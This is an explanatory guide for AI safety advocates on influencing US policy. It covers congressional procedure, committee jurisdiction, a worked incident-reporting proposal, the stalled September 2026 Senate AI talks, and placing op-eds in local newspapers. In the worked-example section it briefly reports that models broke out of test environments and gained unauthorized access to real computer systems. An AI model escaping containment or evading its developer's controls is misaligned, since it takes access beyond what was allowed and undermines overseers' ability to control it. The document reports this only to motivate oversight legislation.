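# How AI safety researchers and advocates can influence US policy

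## Who makes AI policy in the United States

AI safety is the study of how advanced artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Researchers and campaigners who work on it often want government to act, for example by requiring companies to let outsiders test their most capable models or by funding a federal testing laboratory. In the United States, several bodies share these decisions. Congress writes federal law, the president signs or vetoes it, federal agencies carry it out, and the fifty state legislatures pass their own laws.

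Congress has passed no comprehensive AI safety law. In 2025 and 2026, its Republican majority largely promoted AI development and declined to restrict the technology, according to the Reuters report *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (Claims Journal, 2026). Democrats won the November 2026 elections and take control of both chambers in January 2027.

### The path of a bill

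Any member of the House of Representatives or the Senate can introduce a bill, and the sponsor controls every word until then. An aide usually works out what the bill should do, with suggestions from committee staff, agencies and outside groups. Attorneys in the chamber's Office of the Legislative Counsel then turn the result into statutory language. An outsider who wants a different definition at this stage has to persuade one aide and, through the aide, one member, while the same change can require a vote later.

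The bill then goes to the committee that handles its subject. For example, a bill from Senators Ted Cruz (R-Texas) and Raphael Warnock (D-Georgia) to create a commission on AI ethics went to the Senate Commerce Committee, News From The States reported. The committee's chair decides which bills get a hearing, where witnesses testify, and which get a markup, where members debate and amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. Only committee members can offer amendments at a markup, and they often start from the chair's rewrite of the sponsor's bill. Most bills never get that far. They lapse when the two-year Congress ends, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them.

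A committee amendment can replace a bill's entire text. The Future of AI Innovation Act would have given the US AI Safety Institute, a government body for testing AI models, a basis in law. At a markup, Cruz offered an amendment to replace the bill with a ten-year moratorium on President Biden's executive order on AI and anything similar. Axios (2024) reported that no other senator supported it. Cruz still got much of what he wanted. Supporters had hoped to attach several AI measures to a must-pass bill, one that Congress has to enact regularly (chiefly the annual defense and spending bills), but Cruz and a few other Republican holdouts kept the measures out.

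A bill that clears committee still needs time on the floor, which is limited, and party leaders decide which bills get it. In the House, the majority's leaders choose what comes up, and the Rules Committee, which answers to the Speaker, usually decides which amendments members may offer. Senators have more freedom. Much of the Senate's business runs on unanimous consent, so one objection can delay a bill for days, and ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes out of 100. Even a bill with sponsors from both parties may not get a vote. In September 2026, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were still pressing congressional leaders to schedule a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

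Floor votes do sometimes change a bill in important ways. In 2025 the Republican budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate could pass by simple majority, contained a provision from Senator Ted Cruz that would have imposed a moratorium on state AI regulation. Senators voted nearly unanimously to remove it, according to Mollenkamp's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals*.

The House and Senate must then pass identical text. For a large bill, they may appoint a conference committee, drawn mostly from the committees that wrote the two versions. Its members and their aides negotiate a single text, which each chamber must accept or reject whole. More often, the chambers skip the conference and send the bill back and forth, or leaders' staff settle the differences in private. In November 2026, for example, the Senate unanimously passed a boxing bill, which then went back to the House for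 another vote, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Republican News*. Very few people can change a bill at this stage, and they often have only days to do it.

The bill finally goes to the president, who can sign or veto it but cannot strike out a clause. The president can influence the wording earlier by threatening a veto, because a believable threat makes the drafters cut whatever provoked it. Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber.

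### Congressional offices and committee staff

A House member may employ up to 18 permanent staff, divided between Washington and the home district. Senators have larger budgets, which rise with their state's population. In both chambers, the chief of staff runs the office and advises the member on politics, while the legislative director supervises policy work and recommends how to vote. Legislative assistants work under the director, and each covers a set of issues. In a House office, the assistant who covers AI may also cover telecommunications, energy and veterans, and may be the only person in the office who has read a given AI bill.

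Legislative correspondents draft replies to constituents' mail and often hope to become legislative assistants. A communications director handles the press, and a scheduler controls the member's calendar. Staff assistants answer phones and greet visitors, usually with help from interns. Other aides, based in the district or state, help residents deal with federal agencies and report residents' complaints to the Washington office.

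Committee staff work for a committee's chair or its ranking member, the senior member of the minority party. Many are lawyers or specialists who have handled one subject for years. They draft much of the committee's legislation, including the chair's version of a bill, and write the accompanying report. They also prepare hearings and attend negotiations between the two chambers. A legislative assistant whose member does not sit on the committee can do none of this, and can usually offer at most a cosponsorship, a letter or a vote on the final text. For anyone who wants particular words in a law, one aide on the right committee is therefore often more useful than dozens of friendly offices elsewhere.

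A member who leads on an issue, however, tends to have staff who know it well. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is one of her party's main voices on AI, and her deputy chief of staff, Francis Grubar, told Reuters about two bills she plans for 2027. One would require independent experts to evaluate leading models against safety standards. The other would clarify that companies can be liable when their AI systems act harmfully.

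### The White House, the agencies and the states

The president can tell agencies how to use the powers and money they already have, usually through an executive order. The president also conducts diplomacy and chooses who runs those agencies. Executive orders can be issued and revoked quickly. Biden signed a long one on AI in October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. The White House decides some questions almost entirely on its own. For example, Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the ranking Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and 16 colleagues wanted a formal agreement with China on the development, testing and use of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). They had to ask Trump to negotiate it with Xi Jinping, according to the committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails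 With Xi Jinping*.

Congress gives federal agencies the authority to write binding rules, publish guidance, run tests, buy technology and take companies to court. The Commerce Department controls exports of advanced chips and houses the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops ways to measure and test AI systems. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers about their products. An agency program that no statute authorizes is easier to change or end, so supporters of the AI Safety Institute wanted Congress to pass one. Congress did not, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute and gave it a new mission. The exact words of a statute have also mattered more since 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

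State legislatures can regulate most companies that do business in their state, and they decide much of the law on liability, consumer protection, insurance and schools. They have moved faster than Congress on AI, and California and New York have both enacted laws on frontier models. As in Congress, bills go through committees and two chambers (except in Nebraska, which has one), and then to the governor to sign. But many legislatures meet for only part of the year, and their members have far fewer staff than members of Congress.

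Federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption, because the Constitution makes federal statutes supreme. Congress can preempt state law explicitly by forbidding states to regulate a subject. Courts can also find preemption where a company cannot obey both laws, or where federal rules are so comprehensive that they leave nothing for states to add. A federal law can instead set a minimum and let states demand more. A federal AI bill can therefore strengthen or weaken the rules companies face, depending on a sentence or two about preemption. A president's order ordinarily cannot displace state law without authority from Congress. The proposed 2025 moratorium would have broadly banned state AI rules by statute.

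### Congress after the 2026 election

The new Congress begins in early January 2027. Senate Democrats chose Chuck Schumer of New York as majority leader on December 1, and Hakeem Jeffries, also of New York, is the incoming Speaker of the House, according to MPR News' *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). The Democratic Party has said the speed of AI development demands action, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026).

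The majority immediately gains control of the committees. Chairs set the agenda and can compel testimony, while the minority can only request it. In October 2026 Zoe Lofgren of California and other senior House Democrats wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX, asking for details of their security practices and of cases in which AI tools took actions their designers did not intend. The companies could have ignored that letter, but from January a committee can back such a request with a subpoena. Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, has already called for AI executives to testify under oath. The majority party also hires most of a committee's staff, so some aides who spent two years writing alternatives will soon write the base text of bills.

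Passing a law is much harder. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote in a November 2026 letter from his office that his party could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. That is four short of the 60 votes needed to end debate on most bills, and eleven short of the 67 needed to override a veto when every senator votes. Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules. Ed Mills, who manages policy research at the financial firm Raymond James, still told Reuters that "the probability of legislation is much higher than people anticipate". Mills argued that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition, and that Democrats could try to put AI provisions into must-pass bills. Must-pass bills look like the more dependable route, since nobody can control when a crisis happens.

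### Committee jurisdiction and the proposed select committee

Hickenlooper addressed his letter, dated November 19, to Schumer and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who were then competing to lead the Senate Democrats. He asked for a "day-one plan for responsible regulation", with support for outside evaluation of AI models, measures against cyber and biological risks, and rules to hold companies accountable. He also suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human direction, and proposed a new Select Committee on AI that "could complement the work of our other relevant committees".

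Others had already called for a select committee. Sen. Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked Senate leaders for a bipartisan one from the start of the next Congress (Sen. Gallego's office, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*). Sen. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico wanted one to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). House Democrats were preparing a version with subpoena power, according to a Politico report relayed by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, has argued for a single committee of both chambers in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*. But the day after Hickenlooper's letter, Democratic senators were still debating how best to establish guardrails quickly, according to the Associated Press' *Senator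 proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

A new AI panel meant to "complement" existing Senate committees could still threaten their jurisdiction, which is the right to handle a subject and write the text of bills on it. Several committees already have jurisdiction over part of AI. Commerce covers NIST and much of technology policy, Judiciary covers liability and copyright, Armed Services covers military uses, Banking covers export controls, and Finance covers trade and taxes. Senators work for years to lead these committees. Cruz has used his place on Commerce to fight AI bills he disliked, and his influence there depends on the committee continuing to receive them. Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on Finance, may also want to protect his committee's role. Senators in such positions will want to know whether a new panel would take bills from their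 committees and whether it could write its own.

The case for a new panel is that AI cuts across all these boundaries and that the Senate, in Hickenlooper's words, "is acting too slowly". A select committee could hire specialists and keep attention on AI between crises. But it would need members, staff and rules before it could start work, while some existing committees have already begun. Cantwell, who is in line to chair Commerce, released her own principles for AI regulation in October, including a testing role for the federal government, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The House also tends to rely on existing committees. When Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte put forward a joint AI proposal in 2026, the Republican majority leader, Steve Scalise, said he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee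 and its chairman, the Miami Herald reported.

A select committee's powers depend on the resolution that creates it. The Senate's Select Committee on Intelligence can send bills to the floor. The House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party cannot, and has to work through hearings, investigations and recommendations. Even so, the American Institute of Physics notes that the House committee's work often has implications for universities, agencies and researchers beyond their dealings with China. If the Senate models an AI committee on the House one, an advocate could use it to get testimony on the record, but would still need the Commerce Committee or another standing committee to put a testing requirement into a bill.

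## Choosing the decision, the request and the moment

An advocate who wants the government to reduce AI risk first has to find a decision that a particular official can make. The advocate then finds out who is writing the text and when changes to it will close, writes the request (the one specific action the official should take) in words the official could adopt, and lists everyone who must agree. Timing matters too, because officials who ignore an issue for years may suddenly want to act on it for a week or two.

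### From a concern to a clause

The request "The Senate Commerce Committee should make testing mandatory in the chair's AI bill" names a decision, and anyone can check afterwards whether the committee did it, which isn't possible with a request as broad as "Congress should regulate frontier AI." The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) helped lead a campaign with a similarly specific request. Its *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated September 9, asked President Trump to publish the voluntary framework behind his June executive order on frontier models. The document already existed, and one official could release it.

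The next job is to find the person who is writing the text. Tom Kalil, who worked in the White House under Presidents Clinton and Obama, had the motto "Talk to who owns the paper." In Statecraft's *Three Principles for Running a White House Office*, he recalled that people used to ask how he got a line into the State of the Union address, and the answer was that he had talked to the speechwriter. Kalil argues that governments act through documents, such as a bill, an executive order, a proposed rule or a call for research proposals. He advises people to ask which document someone would have to create or edit, and who has it on their screen.

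Kalil also described people who skip this question. They decide that a research area deserves more attention, hold workshops, write a report on the gaps, get agencies to approve it and put it online, but nobody has to act on it. AI safety researchers have reason to take this warning seriously, because publication counts as success in their profession.

The chance to change a bill's text can end well before any vote. After introducing the bill, the sponsor no longer has sole control of the wording, and the committee sets a deadline for amendments, often only a day or two before a markup. The simplest way to learn these dates is to ask the aide more than once, because they change. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Cruz cancelled a Commerce Committee markup before the August 2026 recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

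The request should then go to the aide as draft wording with a short explanation. Congress's attorneys will rewrite the draft, so legal polish matters less than deciding such things as which companies it covers and what happens if they don't comply. Kalil used the same method with his own boss. He offered to draft an email to a cabinet secretary and asked whether his boss would send it, instead of handing over a problem to solve.

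Finally, the advocate lists the people who can stop the decision, including any whose support looks secure. In June 2025 Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed with Cruz on a weaker version of his moratorium on state AI laws. She was the one person whose support Cruz had to keep. Advocacy groups then argued that this version had a loophole that would end Tennessee's protections for children and artists. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reports that Blackburn withdrew from the agreement and joined Democrats in an effort to remove the moratorium entirely.

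### Kalil's magic laptop

Kalil noticed that many visitors to the White House could explain why their subject was important but not what they wanted the administration to do. To help them, he devised a thought experiment that he later described for the Federation of American Scientists. You have a laptop, and any press release you write on it comes true. The release needs a headline that states the goal, a few paragraphs of context, and a list of commitments, each written as "organization A takes action B to achieve goal C". Every organization in it must plausibly be willing and able to act. A company, for instance, will not agree to something that directly harms its shareholders.

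In another version, the president offers to phone anyone, and the visitor has to say whom to call and what to ask. Both versions raise further questions. Why would each person want to take part, and who could credibly ask them? If someone is willing but unable, can anyone else remove the obstacle? What evidence suggests that action B would lead to goal C, and what could go wrong?

### A worked example: reporting AI incidents

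In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Suppose an advocate wants the federal government to learn of every such incident within days. The headline on the magic laptop might be "AI developers will report serious incidents to the government within 72 hours".

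The body of the release then has to name the actors. In it, Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's likely next chair, puts a reporting clause in the AI bill she brings before the committee, and a Republican member cosponsors the clause. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the AI Safety Institute) publishes a reporting form and assigns staff to read the reports. The document to change is therefore the chair's base text, which a committee aide keeps, and the best time to change it is before the chair introduces it.

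The wording for that aide could be as short as this:

> A developer of a frontier model shall report a covered incident to the Center within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it occurred. A covered incident is an event in which a frontier model, during testing or use, gains access to a computer system without the system owner's permission, or evades the developer's controls in a way that could cause serious harm.

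The words "during testing or use" matter because the summer's incidents happened in tests, and a clause limited to released products would have missed them. The 72-hour deadline and the "reasonable belief" trigger follow a 2022 federal law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, so a nervous aide can cite a precedent.

The list of people who must agree is longer than the clause:

| Who | What they would have to do | Likely objection | What an advocate can offer |
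|---|---|---|---|
| The chair's committee aide | Put the clause in the base text | Too many competing requests | Finished wording and a one-page explanation |
| A Republican on the committee | Cosponsor the clause | It gives the executive branch too much power | A duty to report, with no power to block a model |
| The Center | Receive the reports and act on them | Too few staff | A cost estimate for the committees that write spending bills |
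| AI developers | Comply, and preferably not lobby against it | Leaks of security flaws and trade secrets | Confidentiality rules |
| House committee leaders | Accept the same words | They have their own bill | Matching text for a House sponsor |
| The president | Sign the bill | Opposition to mandatory rules | A place in a bill he wants to sign |

Most of these people could plausibly say yes. California already requires the largest developers to report incidents, and New York's requirement takes effect on January 1, 2027, so the companies need reporting procedures anyway. The Center is the weakest part of the plan because it may well be, in Kalil's terms, willing but unable, and the reports won't protect anyone if nobody reads them. The evidence question is also difficult, since a broad definition could make a serious incident hard to find among hundreds of trivial ones. An advocate should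 test the definition on the summer's cases and some ordinary software faults before sending it to anyone.

### Policy windows

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon explained why timing matters so much. In the late 1970s he conducted 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transportation policy in Washington. He concluded that three "streams" run through government largely independently of one another. The first is problems, which officials notice because of a disaster, a statistic or complaints. The second is proposals, which specialists refine for years whether or not anyone in power is interested. The third is politics, which consists of elections, changes of personnel and the public mood.

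A policy window is a short period in which an issue has attention and officials are willing to act on it. It opens when a new problem or a political change lets people attach their proposals to it. Some windows are predictable, such as the annual budget or the start of a new Congress, while others follow events such as a plane crash or a scandal. A window can close because officials feel they have dealt with the problem or give up after failing to, because the event fades from the news, because the people in office change, or because nobody has a workable proposal.

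Kingdon's account is easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. People tend to identify a window by the law that came out of it, which makes the theory hard to refute. A widely announced window that led to no law is therefore an especially useful case, and there was one in AI policy in September 2026.

### The Senate talks of September 2026

Senators John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced an AI bill together in an earlier Congress. In late July 2026 Thune, the Senate majority leader, said he had been working on new legislation "for quite a while", according to Reuters' *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026).

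On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years in research at Anthropic and OpenAI, and wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence. He warned that some people developing AI thought it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans".

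Lawmakers responded the next day. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. OpenAI emailed congressional offices urging them to pass "foundational AI safety legislation", according to a Punchbowl News report relayed by IAPP. Democrats led the calls for new rules, but some Republicans joined them. Representative Anna Paulina Luna asked Speaker Mike Johnson for a special session on AI.

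Semafor reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week (Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026). Klobuchar, Thune and Cruz were negotiating the bill, and people who knew about the talks called it the only realistic chance of AI safety legislation before the November elections.

The optimism lasted about a day. By September 11 the senators disagreed about how far the bill should go, and Cantwell had aired her concerns on X, according to Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026). Rozen's Reuters report from the same day, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026), described the terms under discussion. Developers would have a "duty of care" to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block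 the release of certain models, and federal courts would have a role in those decisions. The draft would also override state AI laws, Stan wrote, and the negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. They had not published any text.

The Senate returned on Monday, September 14, after a five-week break. Thune said that "Congress has a job to do" and that he hoped to reintroduce the bill soon. Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The House was a more immediate obstacle. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reported that Republican leaders there gave no sign that they would keep members in Washington after that week to work on AI. Even a quick Senate vote would probably not have produced a law before the election.

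On September 16 Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, described the window before the election as "essentially shut". The same day, a coalition of twenty organizations and five individuals sent its minimum terms to Thune, Chuck Schumer and the rest of the Senate in a letter that ARI (2026) published. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Institute for Family Studies and the Future of Life Institute. The coalition asked for binding safety standards set by the government and not the companies, mandatory independent audits of AI models, and a federal minimum that left states free to go further.

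These terms conflicted with the bill on the points that divided the senators. On September 23, Thune told Axios that Democrats had two main objections. They wanted to require testing before release, which the bill made voluntary, and Cantwell wanted the Commerce Department to have authority to write AI rules. Thune feared this would give the executive branch too much power. Klobuchar was still trying to win over Cantwell and Senator Chris Coons of Delaware, according to Kight's *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails* (2026). Six days later, Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported that the talks had stalled.

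The Democrats already held their position before the letter. The letter may have made them hold it more firmly, but nobody outside the talks could compare drafts from before and after it. It also contained no bill text, so any signatory who wanted particular words in the bill still had to get them to Klobuchar's or Cantwell's aides.

Disagreements with Anthropic were another obstacle. Sources told Punchbowl that they had put the bill on hold when the three senators were close to proposing it, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to…* Anthropic had its own draft bill. It wanted companies to disclose risks publicly and objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power of injunction.

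By early December there was no public sign of a bill from the three senators. Anything they introduced in the last weeks of the year would lapse in January, when Thune loses control of the Senate schedule and Cruz stops chairing the committee. Cantwell, whose objections helped hold up the bill, will probably oversee the next one.

### What the resignation caused

According to IAPP, Semafor's sources said that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill. But the resignation cannot explain the bill's origins, because Thune had already described his work on it in July, and Axios' *Thune urges "light touch" on AI regulations* (2025) had mentioned his earlier AI bill with Klobuchar more than a year before.

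The summer's security incidents had also drawn officials' attention to the issue before Coxon wrote anything. On September 3, five days before the resignation, the sponsors of several state AI laws said in New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) that the incidents "should serve as a warning shot to us all". Senator Josh Hawley's plan to investigate OpenAI concerned a July cyberattack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Senate Democrats had begun pressing the administration on August 4, in a letter about its unpredictable oversight of frontier models, according to Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

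Coxon probably drew more attention to the issue and sped up the response. Reuters found the reaction broader than after earlier warnings from AI company staff, with statements from lawmakers who rarely join these debates. Kight and colleagues noted that much of Washington's argument about AI had until then been about data centers and electricity bills. But OpenAI was lobbying for a federal law that week, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Thune about AI safety before publicly issuing his own warning, so nobody can say how much of the response would have happened without Coxon. The resignation gave lawmakers a reason to speak that week, but the incidents look like the deeper cause because they gave lawmakers something to regulate.

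Some people doubted Coxon's account. In *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, published on the conservative site Townhall on September 10, Bolt (2026) wrote that new information raised questions about the resignation. Skeptics have long suspected that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem all-powerful, and Coxon denied that the posts were a "marketing stunt". Trump called the wider fears a hoax. Thune thought the threats were real but complained of "fear mongering". An advocate can avoid most of this argument by citing the incidents instead of Coxon, since the companies themselves announced them.

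### Whether a window rewards a ready draft

People who work on policy often say that when there is an opening to pass legislation, whoever already has a draft has an advantage. Events in September 2026 partly support this. When the issue drew attention, the senators with an old bill became the center of the negotiations within two days, while Sanders could only promise a bill. But Cantwell had a role in the negotiations because of her committee seat, and she could object to other senators' drafts without having her own. She did not release her principles until October, after the talks had stalled.

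A draft did not lead to a law, however, and had not in 2024 either. That May, Schumer released a bipartisan plan for AI legislation, and senators hoped for $32 billion a year in non-defense AI funding. Several bills were ready, but the Commerce Committee had to reschedule its markup several times, according to Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024), and a few Republicans kept the measures out of must-pass legislation.

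The 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks is a more encouraging example. In May 2021, a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline, a major fuel supply line for the East Coast. House and Senate members wrote reporting bills that year but failed to get one into the final defense bill in December. Because the text was already written, Congress could pass it as part of a large spending bill in March 2022, weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine.

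A draft prepared in advance can still be bad policy. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The law professor Roberta Romano later argued that several of its corporate governance rules were old proposals that advocates had been promoting for years, and that research gave little reason to expect them to work.

These few well-known cases cannot show how often a draft changes the outcome, but they suggest that agreement is harder to get than a draft. The Senate negotiators had a bill and still could not settle who should test models, whether testing should be mandatory or what should happen to state laws. All three disputes were foreseeable. Before the next chance to pass legislation, an advocate might do more good by finding wording on one of them that a Democratic and a Republican aide can both accept than by writing another complete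 bill.

### Waiting for a crisis or pressing now

Some advocates would save their effort until officials are already paying attention. An aide who covers AI and several other subjects has little time for a bill that will not move, and repeated requests can use up goodwill. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht expected deadlock until the 2026 elections and an opportunity afterwards. A supporter quoted in Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* thought a federal framework could pass, but only if Trump endorsed it and subdued its opponents on the right. If passage depends on Trump doing so, more meetings with legislative assistants will not remove the obstacle, though a crisis might.

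For the worst AI risks, waiting for a crisis may mean waiting for the harm the law was supposed to prevent. Lawmakers may also write their response in a few days, with help from people they already know. A researcher who first contacts an office that week has to compete with companies that have been visiting for years. Opponents of regulation can also use an opening for legislation. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would have displaced state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

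There is a strong case for preparing now because much of the work costs little and stays useful. An advocate can test a definition, learn which aide is writing the bill and find a cosponsor without waiting for a crisis. Predictable windows also deserve more effort than unpredictable ones. One opens soon, in January 2027, when Democratic committee staff will start writing new base texts. Large public campaigns cost more and their effects fade quickly, so it makes sense to save them until a specific text is about to be finalized.

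A harder disagreement is about what to accept when a window opens. In September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for "meaningful action over policy perfection". The coalition that wrote to the Senate rejected any bill that fell below its minimum, and warned in particular against trading strong state laws for weaker federal standards. Kingdon's work gives the coalition some support, since Congress can pass a weak law and believe it has dealt with the problem. But refusal also has a downside, since the window closed and the country still had no federal safety standard. The coalition's position is most convincing against a bill that displaces state law, because a weak version could leave people with less protection than they have now. Refusing a modest federal bill that left state laws alone would be much harder to justify.

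## Writing and placing an opinion piece in a metropolitan newspaper

An op-ed is a signed opinion article by someone outside the newspaper's staff. An advocate who knows which official can grant a specific request can use an op-ed to put that request in front of the official's voters. Experiments suggest that op-eds can also shift readers' opinions, but an advocate who wants a clause in a bill mainly needs one official's office to notice the article.

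### Why a local paper can be the better choice

Competition for space in national newspapers is stiff, and an unknown author has few advantages, but a local connection helps at other papers. Pace University (2025) tells its faculty that nearly all papers like to feature local authors, partly because they are likely to know more about local issues than outsiders. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Opinion submission guidelines* favor local subjects, or national ones with a strong link to the region. A computer scientist at a Philadelphia university therefore has an advantage at the Inquirer that she would not have in New York.

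Local papers still reject most submissions. In *Why I write, how I edit* (2025), David Banks, the commentary editor of the Minnesota Star Tribune, estimated that the paper publishes "maybe 5%" of what it receives. The op-ed editor of the Los Angeles Times likewise described submitting as a numbers game in D'Agostino's interview *What Makes a Great Op-Ed?* (2025).

Congressional offices also watch local papers closely. RESULTS, an advocacy group that trains volunteers to lobby Congress, says that staff go through the local paper every morning and clip articles for their member. Its *Your voice in opinion media makes a difference* (2026) says that an article naming the member is "sure" to reach them. *Writing to Newspapers*, a guide for volunteers who campaign on AI risk, also says that politicians monitor the papers to learn what voters think. Both guides are meant to encourage people to write,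 and "sure" is too strong, but the basic claim is plausible because tracking press coverage of the member is an ordinary part of a communications director's job.

A national paper makes more sense when the target is the president or a cabinet secretary, or when the author is famous. In August 2026 the billionaire investor Stanley Druckenmiller criticized Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, his former protégé, in the Wall Street Journal. The article circulated widely in Washington, according to *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (Albergotti, 2026). Few AI safety researchers have that kind of standing with the official they want to reach.

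### Op-eds, letters and editorials

An op-ed usually runs 600 or 700 words, which is enough to explain an unfamiliar problem, make a request and answer an objection. The format suits subjects most readers have never thought about, such as AI incident reporting.

A letter to the editor is short, has room for one point, and usually responds to something the newspaper has printed. RESULTS advises writing within 48 hours of the article, so a letter is the best choice when a local paper has just covered an AI bill and a vote is near. A letter is also more likely to be printed than an op-ed. According to the Star Tribune's *A guide to Strib Voices* (2024), the paper prints six to eight letters a day from the several dozen it usually receives. Its editors try to cover topics in proportion to how many readers write about them, so five people who each write their own letter on a bill improve the chance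 that one of them appears.

An editorial gives the newspaper's own opinion. A board of opinion journalists, separate from the newsroom, decides what it will say. An advocate cannot submit an editorial but can ask the board for a meeting. The Star Tribune's board gets some of its ideas from meetings with community leaders, officials and citizens' groups, and then assigns a member to do more reporting. This takes time, and the board may come out against the advocate's position. Asking for an editorial makes the most sense when a bill is already a public controversy in the state and the advocate can bring several respected residents to the meeting. It is a poor way to promote an obscure clause, because the board would first have to care about the subject.

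### Choosing the newspaper and the author

The right newspaper depends on which official the advocate wants to reach. For a senator it is usually the largest paper in the state, and for a House member the one that covers the district. The advocate should then check that the paper still takes op-eds. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette no longer runs an opinion section, and The OpEd Project's *Submission Information*, a directory last updated in October 2025, lists the Milwaukee Journal Sentinel as not accepting op-eds. Searching the paper's archive also helps, since an editor who ran an article on AI regulation last week is unlikely to want another.

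The author should be someone the official would recognize or not want to ignore. For a piece on AI and cyberattacks, that could be the head of computer security at a local hospital, a sheriff, or a professor at the state university. A researcher from a think tank in Washington or San Francisco usually knows more about the bill but can't vote in the state, and can help more by checking the facts. The Star Tribune's editors say formal expertise adds credibility but is not mandatory, while the Chicago Tribune, according to The OpEd Project, wants some expertise or direct personal experience. A local figure and a technical expert can write the piece together, but the Inquirer allows no more than two authors.

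### Writing the piece

Editors want a news peg, a recent or upcoming event that gives them a reason to run the article now. USC Dornsife's *How to Write an Op Ed* (2023) suggests that writers whose subject is not yet timely look for a future date when it will be. This is good advice for legislation, because hearings and markups are often scheduled before reporters pay attention to them.

The article should make one specific request and name the legislator who can grant it, as in "Sen. Smith should cosponsor the reporting clause before the committee votes". The author should write about the legislator in the third person, because the Inquirer does not accept open letters. RESULTS recommends making the opinion clear in the first paragraph, which also helps an aide who reads only that paragraph.

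Researchers often write in jargon. An author might write that Congress should "mandate third-party dangerous-capability evaluations of frontier systems". A newspaper reader would understand this better: "Before a company releases its most powerful AI model, an outside laboratory should check whether it could help someone make a biological weapon." The second version is longer, but the reader learns what the test is for.

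Banks advises authors to write as if talking to a friend who sometimes disagrees with them, and to know the opposing arguments better than they know their own. The usual objections to AI bills are cost, lost jobs and competition with China. An article that doesn't address them is easy to rebut, and the Star Tribune welcomes rebuttals, which it calls counterpoints.

### Submission rules and deadlines

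Most metropolitan papers ask for op-eds of similar length, but their rules on AI differ. The table adds the rules of Salt Lake City's Deseret News, from *Submit a letter to the editor or op-ed*, to the two sets above. The Los Angeles Times' length and exclusivity rules come from The OpEd Project, and its AI rule comes from Abu-Fadel (2026), *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense*.

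| Newspaper | Op-ed | Letter | Exclusivity | AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Philadelphia Inquirer | About 700 words | Up to 200 words | Nothing that has appeared elsewhere in print or online | Nothing written by AI or with its help |
| Minnesota Star Tribune | Up to 700 words | Up to 250 words | Exclusive to the paper | No rule in its 2024 guide |
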